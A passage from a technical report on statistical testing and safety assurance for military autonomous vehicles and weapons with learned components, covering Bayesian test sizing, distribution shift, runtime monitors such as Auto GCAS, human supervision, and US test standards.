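The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, but the targets are much stricter. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to cover the necessary distance. Showing that self-driving cars match the death rate of American drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, takes 275 million miles without a death.

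That figure is calculated without using anything known about the car beforehand. Bayesian inference includes such knowledge through a prior, which spreads the assessor's belief over the possible failure rates and is then updated with the test results. When the test produces few or no failures, though, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and assessors can seldom justify one shape over another.

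*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only as much prior belief as the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

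If the test has no failures, the worst prior is simple. It places a system that meets the goal exactly at the goal, and one that does not just above the claimed limit, where it is hardest to catch. With prior confidence θ, a goal of g failures per hour and a claimed limit of r, the confidence after T hours without failure is:

θe^(−gT) ÷ (θe^(−gT) + (1 − θ)e^(−rT))

For the supply vehicles, r is one collision per 10,000 hours. Suppose that the engineers aimed for one per 100,000, that the collision rate stays constant, and that the test has no collisions. The hours needed for 95 per cent confidence are then:

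| Prior confidence that the fleet meets the goal | Hours without a collision | Days for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 204 |
| 70% | 23,300 | 146 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 52 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

With 90 per cent prior confidence, the test shrinks from 187 days to 52. The 4,800 hours available to a monthly model would then support a claim of about one collision per 6,000 hours, compared with one per 1,600 without the prior. With 50 per cent prior confidence, the cautious method needs more testing than the simple rule. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. An assessor who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the cars met a goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers needed 69 million miles of testing instead of 275 million, while one who was 10 per cent sure needed 476 million.

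Some safety specialists support the method. Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes it on the grounds that high prior confidence could make testing feasible. According to the advice to ONR, the method is consistent with the nuclear regulator's demand for a margin of caution.

In the bottom row of the table, an assessor who is 95 per cent sure before the test needs no test. This is dangerous because it gives a team with a deadline an incentive to feel confident. As a check on that confidence, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a supplier's last n products all met their targets, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that the next one will do so is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A supplier would need eight successes out of eight to reach 90 per cent, and the eight products would have to be similar to the new one. Few suppliers of military detectors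 could show such a record. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the premise that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better basis for high prior confidence is a simple safety device without machine learning that engineers can verify by conventional means. The 90 per cent would then rest mainly on that device rather than on the network.

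A single failure adds more to the required testing under this method than under the simple rule. Suppose that the assessor also believes that no such fleet could do better than one collision per 10 million hours. After one collision, the requirement rises from 8,300 hours to about 76,600, compared with 47,440 under the simple rule. Under what is now the worst prior, a fleet that meets the goal would almost never hit anyone, so the collision is strong evidence that this fleet doesn't meet it. A supplier can't choose this method for its shorter test and then switch to the simple rule after a collision.

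The records must also include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extended the method to components that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The distinction makes no difference if there are no failures. But in one of their scenarios, an assessor who knows the type of a single failure loses all confidence, and no number of further successes restores it. An assessor whose log records only that a failure occurred calculates that a finite number of further successes would restore it. The less detailed log therefore leads to a more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors are trying to be cautious.

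Stronger prior knowledge about each type of failure removes the deadlock, so the result is a reason to be cautious about sparse records, not to give up after one miss. The log for the supply vehicles should record failures to detect people separately from unnecessary stops for shadows.

### When tests resemble use

All these sums rest on conditions that a supplier can easily forget. Ladkin and Littlewood's list includes the following:

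- The chance of failure stays constant.
- Each trial is independent of the ones before it.
- The testers notice every failure.
- The inputs in the test have the same distribution as the inputs in service.

The third condition matters for a driverless truck that may clip someone without anybody noticing. If staff hear about only half the collisions, the fleet needs twice as many hours without a reported collision to support the same claim. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a vehicle brakes does not show that braking was necessary, because nobody saw what would have happened otherwise.

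The fourth condition is usually the hardest to meet. An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in service. For the detector, it would give the share of people who stand, kneel or lie down, the clothes they wear, and the light and weather in which the vehicle meets them. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile in the test must be identical to the one in service, not just similar. They describe software that its developers believed did not depend on satellite navigation. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Thousands of hours of operation without a jammer would not have revealed the problem.

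Distribution shift occurs when inputs in service differ from those in training or testing. The mix of familiar inputs may change, or new ones may appear. In the earlier example, the detector misses half the people kneeling under ponchos, who make up one person in 2,000. A random sample of 29,956 encounters would very likely expose this, with seven or eight misses on average. But suppose the trials take place in a dry summer, when nobody wears a poncho, and the detector passes. In the wet season, one person in 100 may be kneeling under a poncho. The same detector would then miss one person in 200, which is 50 times the limit, and the fleet would have a collision about every 30 hours of calendar time.

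A change in lighting can reduce a network's performance as much as a change in clothing. The runway network trained only on morning images was nearly useless at night, and testing it only in the morning would not have revealed this.

Soldiers may cause a distribution shift themselves. If enemy drones start attacking people along the supply tracks, troops will cover themselves with whatever hides them from a camera, and this may also hide them from the detectors on their own vehicles. Tests on the supplier's images of last year's uniforms would then overstate how well the detector works.

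Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a self-driving car needs when it moves to a new city. Their car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim there. An assessor who is certain that a second city is no more dangerous needs no further miles, one who is 99 per cent sure needs 19 million, and one who is 80 per cent sure needs 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the strong prior belief about the car applied only to the first city. They treat an updated version of the car in the same way. If a supply fleet moves to a new theatre, the assessor's confidence might well be below 80 per cent, so the supplier should expect to repeat most of the testing.

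These calculations assume that test conditions match real ones, which they never do exactly. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, concedes that the assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculations, because a claim that would not hold even with every condition in its favour is certainly too optimistic. The supplier of the monthly model cannot honestly claim one collision per 10,000 hours from 4,800 hours of driving alone, even if the test conditions matched real ones exactly.

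### An enemy who chooses the encounters

An enemy can change the operational profile, as weather does, but deliberately. Random trials measure the detector's average performance over the people the vehicle happens to encounter. An enemy can look for cases the detector gets wrong and make the vehicle encounter those, so a fault that appeared once in a million encounters during the trials may appear every time.

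The advice to ONR gives the simple example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from YOLOv2, an early version of the detector used in the stop-sign example. On the supply tracks, an enemy might instead hang cloth printed with human figures to halt a convoy within mortar range. Soldiers who walked out to restart the trucks would be at risk. 30,000 flawless encounters with real pedestrians would provide no evidence about whether the trick works.

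Even rare attacks can make the claim false. If one encounter in 1,000 involves deception and the detector fails in half of those, the miss rate from deception alone is one in 2,000, five times the limit. More random testing cannot fix this, because the enemy chooses how often to attack and may attack more often as soon as an attack succeeds.

A supplier can still make two narrower claims. The first is the original miss rate, restricted to encounters that nobody has arranged. The second is how long a skilled team with access to the detector took to find a trick that works on the track. If the team needed an afternoon, the accountable person should assume that the enemy could find one as quickly. This result goes out of date, so the command summary should give its date and say who tried.

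### What a simulator can add

Simulation is a cheap way to run many more trials. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. A thousand computers, each running in real time, could simulate the fleet's 29,960 hours in about 30 hours. If simulated hours counted as much as real ones, this would solve the problem of the monthly model.

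Whether they count depends on how often the detector would miss a real person but detect the simulated copy. These hidden misses put a floor under the claim:

real miss rate ≤ miss rate in simulation + rate of hidden misses

A million simulated encounters without a miss bring the first term, the miss rate in simulation, below about 3 in a million. To estimate the second term, the rate of hidden misses, engineers must recreate real encounters in the simulator and compare the results. If they compare 3,000 and find no hidden miss, the rate of hidden misses could still be about one in 1,000, and so could the real miss rate. Another billion simulated encounters would not improve the claim. Getting the second term below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 real encounters, and if the detector missed nobody in those, they would support the claim without the simulator.

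Engineers can learn more from each comparison by choosing conditions in which the detector often fails, such as long range in poor light, and checking that the simulator gives a similar miss rate. Good agreement in those conditions is some reason to trust the simulator in others, but this is still an extrapolation. Butler and Finelli's warning about reliability models applies, since a model that is accurate where failures are common may be inaccurate where they are rare. The engineers should also compare the causes of the misses, because a simulator can match the real miss rate even if its misses have different causes.

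Simulation is much better at finding faults than at showing there are none. If the system misses a person in simulation, the team can recreate the situation on a track with a dummy, so the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. Engineers can also concentrate on dangerous scenes, such as a man stepping out from behind a parked truck, and weight the results by how often those scenes occur. Salako and Muhammad list several such methods and note that they generally depend on a validated simulator or detailed data.

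The weighting also works for real trials, where it can save much time on rare conditions. The fleet would need about 600,000 encounters to meet 300 people kneeling under ponchos by chance, but the supplier could instead ask 300 people to do so. If the detector missed none of them, its miss rate for such people would be below 1 per cent. Since they make up one in 2,000 of the people encountered, they would add less than one miss in 200,000 encounters to the total. Staging encounters does not reduce the testing needed for people walking upright in daylight. They make up most of the encounters, so the supplier still needs to test the detector on tens of thousands of them.

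## Limiting what the learned component is trusted to do

Showing by trial that the supply vehicles' detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters, and engineers must repeat much of that work when the supplier retrains it. Relying less on the detector may take less work. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a conventionally built part that checks the learned component in use and overrides it when it leaves safe limits. They pair the monitor with a simple fallback, such as braking to a halt. The Military Aviation Authority recommends such monitors. It also suggests manual overrides and kill switches for uncrewed aircraft whose software keeps adapting.

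This approach is called run-time assurance, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) set out its mathematics in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control from a high-performance controller that engineers can't fully verify to a simpler one that they can. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. The fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the learned component, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. On a supply vehicle, for example, the fallback only needs to stop the vehicle, not complete the delivery.

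### How a lidar stop works

Suppose that the supplier fits each vehicle with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. An ordinary program, with no machine learning in it, then repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. Read the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest solid object in its path.
2. Compare that distance with the distance the vehicle needs to stop.
3. If the object is too close, disconnect the detector and the route planner from the throttle and brakes.
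4. Brake to a halt and stay there until the path is clear.

The second step needs care because the monitor must act while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but is certain to. At 30 km/h, with the braking figures used earlier, a supply vehicle needs about 23 metres to stop. It travels another 0.8 metres between checks, so a limit of 25 metres leaves about a metre to spare.

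For a truck on a flat track, engineers can work out the limit in advance for every speed. This is harder for an aircraft over mountains, because the safe region changes with the terrain. Instead of calculating the whole safe region in advance, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at each step and take over when the simulated path comes too close to the ground. The prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches.

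The fourth step needs a rule for handing control back. If the program released the brakes the moment the distance rose above 25 metres, the vehicle might lurch between braking and driving. Designers can keep the fallback active until a separate condition is met, such as five seconds of clear track or a soldier's permission. A less intrusive kind of monitor makes the smallest change to the learned component's command that keeps the system safe, but it usually needs more computing power.

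### Which claims rest on the monitor

With the lidar stop in place, much of the safety case no longer depends on how the network works. It depends on four claims about conventional equipment:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar registers any person in the path by 25 metres | Range tests with people of different sizes, postures and clothing | Fog, dust, or a man lying in long grass |
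| The vehicle can stop within 25 metres | Brake tests with a full load on every permitted surface | Wet clay |
| The stop signal reaches the brakes whatever the detector does | Code review, inspection of the wiring, and tests with deliberate faults | A computer or power supply that both share |
| A halted vehicle is safe | Hazard analysis of each route | An ambush, or another vehicle close behind |

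Reviewers can trace most of this evidence in the ordinary way, and integrity levels can be applied to the program that sends the stop signal. Hobbs and colleagues add that the monitor does not become harder to check as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't recheck it when that controller changes. This is probably the design's greatest attraction for a supplier who retrains every month. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor should add to confidence in the primary controller and cannot fully replace that confidence.

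The guarantee is only as good as the monitor's assumptions about the vehicle. If wet clay halves the braking force and the limit stays at 25 metres, the vehicle will still be travelling at about 20 km/h when it reaches the person, even if nothing in the program malfunctions.

One monitor may not be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues divide monitors into three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the learned component is known to perform badly, such as poor light. A health guard checks for problems inside the component, for instance by testing whether tiny changes to an image would alter the answer. A behaviour guard checks the component's actions against fixed bounds, as the lidar stop does. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because a guard needs more assurance than the component it monitors. They also describe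 a weakness of the whole arrangement, which is that a small change in a network's input may change its output greatly, and the monitor will not react if every output stays within bounds.

### Two chances to stop

Either the detector or the lidar can stop the vehicle, so it hits a person only if both miss. If each misses 1 person in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss 1 person in 10,000. By the zero-failure rule, 299 encounters without a miss support each sensor's figure at 95 per cent confidence. Testing the combined figure directly would take 29,956 encounters, about 100 times as many. The separate tests can replace the direct test only if the misses are independent.

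When two 95 per cent bounds are multiplied, the simplest argument guarantees only 90 per cent confidence in the result, because either bound could be wrong. The confidence is higher in this case. If the two sensors' combined miss rate were really above 1 in 10,000, both would get through 299 independent encounters without a miss less than once in 400 attempts. Sampling error is therefore a minor worry compared with the possibility that the two sensors fail together.

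Fog can defeat a camera and a lidar at once. Let p be each sensor's miss rate and s the share of its misses that have a cause in common with the other's. The joint rate is then:

joint miss rate = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss | The fleet hits someone about every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 62 days |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 32 days |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 6 days |

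When 10 per cent of misses share a cause, the joint rate is about 1 in 1,000, roughly ten times the limit. These shared-cause misses account for nearly all of that rate, so improving either sensor in clear weather would hardly help. Short tests would probably not reveal the problem, because a run of 299 encounters with both sensors switched on has about a 72 per cent chance of showing no double miss.

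The supplier should therefore look for shared causes by driving in fog, dust and heavy rain. An environment guard could keep the vehicles parked in fog. If it recognised fog nine times in ten, the joint rate would fall to about 1 in 5,500, which is still nearly twice the limit. A different kind of sensor would help more. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component are vulnerable to the same faults, and that mixing algorithms or sensor types reduces the overlap. Fog affects radar much less than it affects light, so radar would pair better with the camera on a foggy route.

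Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar example with two cameras that each find 85 per cent of vehicles. If their failures are independent, they will both miss the same vehicle about 2 per cent of the time. A footnote warns that this figure will vary with weather, time of day and speed, and recommends using a worst-case figure where possible. A safety case that quoted only the 2 per cent would leave out the independence assumption and the conditions that affect the figure.

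### A monitor that has saved pilots

The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since late 2014. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

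In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and says that more than 600 F-16s carry it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, possibly because the two counts date from different times. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to the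 trade magazine Aviation Week.

The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and only their third was to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, override a recovery, or turn the system off.

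These saves are strong evidence that a monitor with a simple fallback can work in combat aircraft, but weaker evidence about machine learning, because the primary controller was a human pilot. The counts also omit flying hours and missed recoveries, so they do not give a failure rate. Civil fallbacks can have even less evidence from service. More than 2,500 aircraft carry Garmin's Autoland, which lands the aircraft in an emergency, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one real activation, which was successful. By the zero-failure rule, one success in one attempt is almost no evidence of reliability. A fallback that rarely operates gathers little evidence in service, so its safety case has to rely on deliberate tests.

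Engineers can follow ASTM F3269, a standard from the American body ASTM International. The 2017 edition was the first ASTM standard for run-time assurance in uncrewed aircraft. It allows several fallbacks, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of closed airspace. If two limits are at risk at once, the switching logic has to rank them. The 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally and, as Hobbs and colleagues put it, "opens the door" to monitors that adjust a command instead of switching it off. A British supplier of ground vehicles could use the design, but would have to justify it separately to the accountable person.

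### What the monitor cannot check

Auto GCAS has one great advantage over the lidar stop, because the ground can be mapped in advance and people on a supply track cannot. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains that Auto GCAS relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain database.

The lidar can detect that something is ahead, but the program can't distinguish a bush from a crouching man. If it stops for everything, the vehicles will hardly move. Suppose the engineers set it to ignore anything lower than 40 centimetres so that grass doesn't trigger a stop. It may then ignore a wounded soldier lying across the track. If the detector also does badly on people lying down, the two sensors share a cause of failure unrelated to the weather.

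The supplier can use the detector to add stops, but any exception the detector can make to the lidar stop must be backed by evidence as strong as the detector would need without a monitor. If the vehicle drives on whenever the detector is confident that the object is only a bush, the detector can overrule the monitor, and a mistake by the detector alone can kill someone. In the worst case, the miss rate returns to the detector's own 1 in 100.

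The difficulty is greater for a weapon that uses machine learning to recognise targets. A conventional program can check that the aiming point lies inside an authorised area, outside a list of protected sites and away from friendly positions. But the weapon needs the learned component because a conventional program can't check that the vehicle in the picture is a missile launcher and not a civilian lorry. The conventional checks may reduce how often a wrong identification leads to deaths, but the claim that the identification is right still depends on the learned component.

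Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simpler design would be enough. A monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for cyber attacks. If trials showed that the lidar stop alone met the supply vehicles' target, the supplier could leave the learned detector out of the braking system.

### When stopping is dangerous

Every fallback must end in a state in which the system can safely remain. A ground vehicle can usually stand still, a fixed-wing aircraft may be able to circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A launched missile has fewer options, since it will come down whether or not its software is working. Designers may be able to make it steer towards empty ground or destroy itself in flight, but each option creates its own hazard.

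Even stopping can be unsafe in war. Suppose each supply vehicle makes one unnecessary stop every ten hours, which adds up to 16 a day across the fleet. These stops are a nuisance on a depot road, but on a track within range of enemy mortars, each one may bring a soldier out to restart a truck. Commanders might reasonably disable the lidar there, as the F-16 pilot predicted would happen to a system with false alarms. The safety case would then have to cover driving without the monitor or forbid it. A better compromise might be a design with two settings, like the one on the F-16, where the setting for dangerous tracks uses a slower speed and a narrower path.

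Holding fire is a good fallback for many offensive weapons. If the monitor on an attack drone detects that the target lies outside the authorised area, the drone can break off. The mission fails, and soldiers who were counting on the strike may suffer, but the weapon has killed nobody by mistake and the commander can often try again.

A missile interceptor is different because the people it protects may die if it does not fire. Suppose a radar track is either an enemy missile that would kill ten people at a base or a friendly aircraft with two people on board, and the interceptor never misses. Holding fire leads to fewer expected deaths only if the track is more than five times as likely to be the aircraft. This threshold depends on the number of people at the base and the chance that another defence will stop the missile. No default action is safe in every case, so a monitor that blocks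 firing whenever it is unsure could increase the risk to life. The safety case has to jointly justify the rates of wrongful firing and of failure to fire.

### Adding a human supervisor

A supplier whose monitor can't check the network's judgement may propose that a human check it instead. That can give little protection, as the Patriot air defence system shows. Patriot tracks incoming missiles and aircraft and fires interceptors at them. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board.

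The British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules covered many such missiles from around the world, rather than just the threat from Iraq. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic request for identification. The operators had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats and too little on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

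Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. It also drew attention to the amount of friendly traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator who approved every engagement would have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

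The same problem applies to machine learning, although Patriot's software did not use it. Suppose a learned classifier mislabels 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000. An operator who has separate information and catches nine in ten of these errors reduces the rate to 1 in 10,000. If the operator sees little except the classifier's label, the shared-cause problem arises again, with the operator as the second channel, and catching only one error in ten leaves the rate at about 1 in 1,100.

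Experiments, mostly with civilians, support the concern. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make some operators worse supervisors. The participants were not trained crews under attack, so the result doesn't predict how often real operators would err, but it is a reason to test them.

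Long experience does not fully solve the problem. An American safety committee for private flying has warned that over-reliance on autopilots and fading manual skills can contribute to fatal crashes (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). Bloomfield and colleagues allow for remote supervision of autonomous vehicles, but say it needs trained staff and "may not be effective in all situations". Their templates do not cover the human's role as a guard, so a supplier who copies them still has to make that part of the argument.

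For the supply vehicles, a remote supervisor would have too little time to perform some tasks. At 30 km/h, a vehicle must start braking about 17 metres from a person to stop in time. If the person comes into view at 30 metres, that leaves 1.5 seconds for the supervisor to notice them and press a button, and for the signal to reach the vehicle. Someone watching 20 video feeds could not do this reliably, so the safety case should claim no credit for it. The supervisor could still keep the fleet parked when fog is forecast, or look through the camera before restarting a halted vehicle, because those decisions can wait a minute or two.

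A safety case may claim credit for a human who has enough time, information that does not come only from the learned component, and a control that works when the component fails. A safety pilot in the cockpit, as on the US Air Force's X-62A test jet, comes much closer to this than an operator approving labels on a screen. The supplier should also measure how often typical operators catch the component's errors. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that they catch more than nine in ten, it would need them to catch 29 staged errors in a row. The supplier should stage the errors without warning during ordinary shifts, because people watch the screen more closely when they know they are being tested, and should spread them across different operators.

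## What United States system safety rules and operational tests contribute

A British buyer who wants supply vehicles within months may find that an American company already makes them. The vehicles would come with hazard analyses that follow American rules, and perhaps with reports of trials by American soldiers. They would not come with a safety case, because American system safety rules do not require one, but much of the material could serve as evidence in a British safety case.

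### Severity, probability and control

American engineers follow the Department of Defense's 2012 standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. In a conference talk that October, also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Gill (2012) divides the process into eight steps. Engineers document their approach, identify the hazards, assess the risks, choose measures to reduce them, implement those measures and check that they work. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and the project team manages it for the rest of the system's life.

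To assess a risk, engineers combine severity with probability. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million. The other three categories, critical, marginal and negligible, cover progressively less harm. A matrix then gives the level of risk:

| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
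| Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to happen at some point | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A supply vehicle that hits someone may kill them, so the hazard is catastrophic. Its probability rating depends on whether the item assessed is one vehicle or the whole fleet. Suppose that the vehicles last ten years, that they have one collision per 10,000 hours, and that one collision in ten is fatal. A single vehicle then has about a one in four chance of killing somebody in its lifetime. An engineer might rate that as remote, which makes the risk serious. The fleet of twenty would kill about six people, which rates as probable and makes the risk high. A team could therefore improve the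 rating by assessing one vehicle instead of the fleet. Stating the expected number of deaths would remove the ambiguity.

The standard does not let engineers rely on severity and probability alone for software, according to a passage quoted in a tutorial from NDIA, an American defence industry association. They must also categorise the software by how much control it has over the hardware. This control category and the severity together give a software criticality index, where 1 is the most critical. The index sets the level of rigour, which is a minimum list of analyses and tests. The right-hand column below comes from the matrix that NDIA reproduces.

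| Control category | What the software does | Index if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Acts on its own, and nothing else can step in safely | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Acts on its own, but an independent safety mechanism has time to step in | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that something else must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | 2 |
| Influential | Gives people information that they use in decisions | 3 |
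| No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth for safety. They can leave out the code analysis at index 2, and both the code and design analyses at index 3.

Without a backup, the detector is autonomous and gets index 1. If the supplier adds the lidar stop described earlier, the detector becomes semi-autonomous but the index stays at 1, which greatly understates how much the stop improves safety. The supplier might argue for the redundant category, but that would only remove the need for code analysis, which matters little for a neural network.

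The standard is more helpful on unfinished work, because it requires an honest record of the risk instead of a blank entry. Under NDIA's steps, engineers who do not complete the tasks must assign the hazard a risk level from a table, and the level for index 1 is high. The detector's supplier, who can't do a conventional design analysis of a neural network, would have to record a high risk, and an official would have to accept it or ask for something better.

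The Pentagon does not seem to have issued a new edition of MIL-STD-882 with a method for machine learning. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, on the reference site AcqNotes, states that engineers must assess the hazards of AI and autonomy within the system safety process. That requirement covers the detector but does not explain how to analyse it. Even for ordinary software, the standard gives only high-level guidance on the tasks, as the software testing company LDRA points out.

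### Evidence without a safety case

The Ministry of Defence has worked out what a British project would have to add. An annex to Part 2 of Def Stan 00-056 describes MIL-STD-882E as process-based. A supplier who follows it should produce much of the necessary evidence, "but without production of the safety case itself". The main additions are these:

- The supplier must write the safety assessment report, which is optional under the American standard, and add a structured argument to it.
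- The supplier must rework the risk matrix around risk to life and ALARP, which leaves out purely financial losses.
- The supplier must propose a scheme for design integrity, which the American standard does not cover at system level.
- The supplier must find other ways to deal with cyber security and data integrity. For the detector, that includes an enemy who tampers with the training images.
- The supplier must write a command summary.

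The annex also applies to equipment that a company has already developed, so the supplier may have to do some of the work after development. An engineer could probably write the missing argument for a winch in a few days, but for the detector the argument is most of the work. Engineers can complete every task on the American list, and record this in a hazard log, without explaining why the test images resemble the people on the supply tracks.

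### Trials by engineers and trials by soldiers

American programmes divide testing into two kinds. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its specification and look for faults that they can still fix cheaply. They might measure the distance at which the detector recognises a dummy. In operational testing, typical military users try to carry out realistic missions with the system. A transport unit might spend a fortnight delivering ammunition at night, with tired soldiers loading the vehicles and somebody playing the enemy.

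The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025, and a companion volume on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. The office responsible for the first guidebook says on the department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

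Each armed service has its own agency for operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans for programmes on an oversight list and reports independently to Congress and the defense secretary. Congress created the post in 1983, after scandals over weapons sent to troops without adequate tests.

DOT&E mainly judges whether systems are operationally effective and suitable. A system is effective if a unit equipped with it can accomplish its mission. It is suitable if troops can keep it in use, which depends on reliability, availability, training and safety, among other things. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found 4 of 11 systems effective and 3 of 13 suitable. Over the previous nine years, 53 per cent were found effective and 48 per cent suitable. The 2025 samples are too small to show a decline, but the results show that operational tests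 often find serious problems.

Suitability depends on more than safety, so a favourable verdict cannot replace a safety claim. Suppose the twenty supply vehicles complete a ten-day trial, deliver 98 per cent of their loads on time and encounter about 1,600 people. Even if their detector missed people at twice the permitted rate, there would be about a 73 per cent chance that the vehicles hit nobody, and the testers might well call the fleet effective and suitable. An unfavourable verdict would not prove the fleet dangerous either, because frequent breakdowns can make vehicles unsuitable without making them likely to hit anyone.

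Test ranges also exclude some of the people a safety case most needs to cover. DOT&E lists safety restrictions among the common limits on its tests. No range officer would let children cross in front of an unproven driverless truck, so an otherwise realistic military trial may include no children. A safety case for a route through a village would need other evidence of how the truck behaves around children, such as trials with child-sized dummies.

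DOT&E could not reach one or more of its verdicts in 10 of its 28 system evaluations for 2025, because early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data. A buyer who wants equipment within months will probably face the same problem, because the trial is likely to be short. The evaluators may be able to describe only progress towards effectiveness or suitability.

### What testers of AI must record

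The main rules for operational tests of learned components are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. They cover AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition route and focus on supervised learning, so the supply vehicle's detector is a typical case. They exclude reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures mature, so they would not cover a route planner built on a language model.

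The manual separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both sides evaluate the model consistently. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It must have no examples in common with the other sets and must include conditions unlike those in the training data. For the detector, it might contain snow scenes even if all the training images came from a dry summer. The testers are supposed to enlarge it over time.

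Test plans and records have to cover much more than a score:

- how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds
- whether users can predict what it will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected
- how closely the test data resemble the training data and the real operating environment
- which data are real and which are synthetic
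- when and how often developers train the model, including any training during the test
- what changes when engineers compress or convert the model for another computer
- the consequences of errors, and any unexpected behaviour

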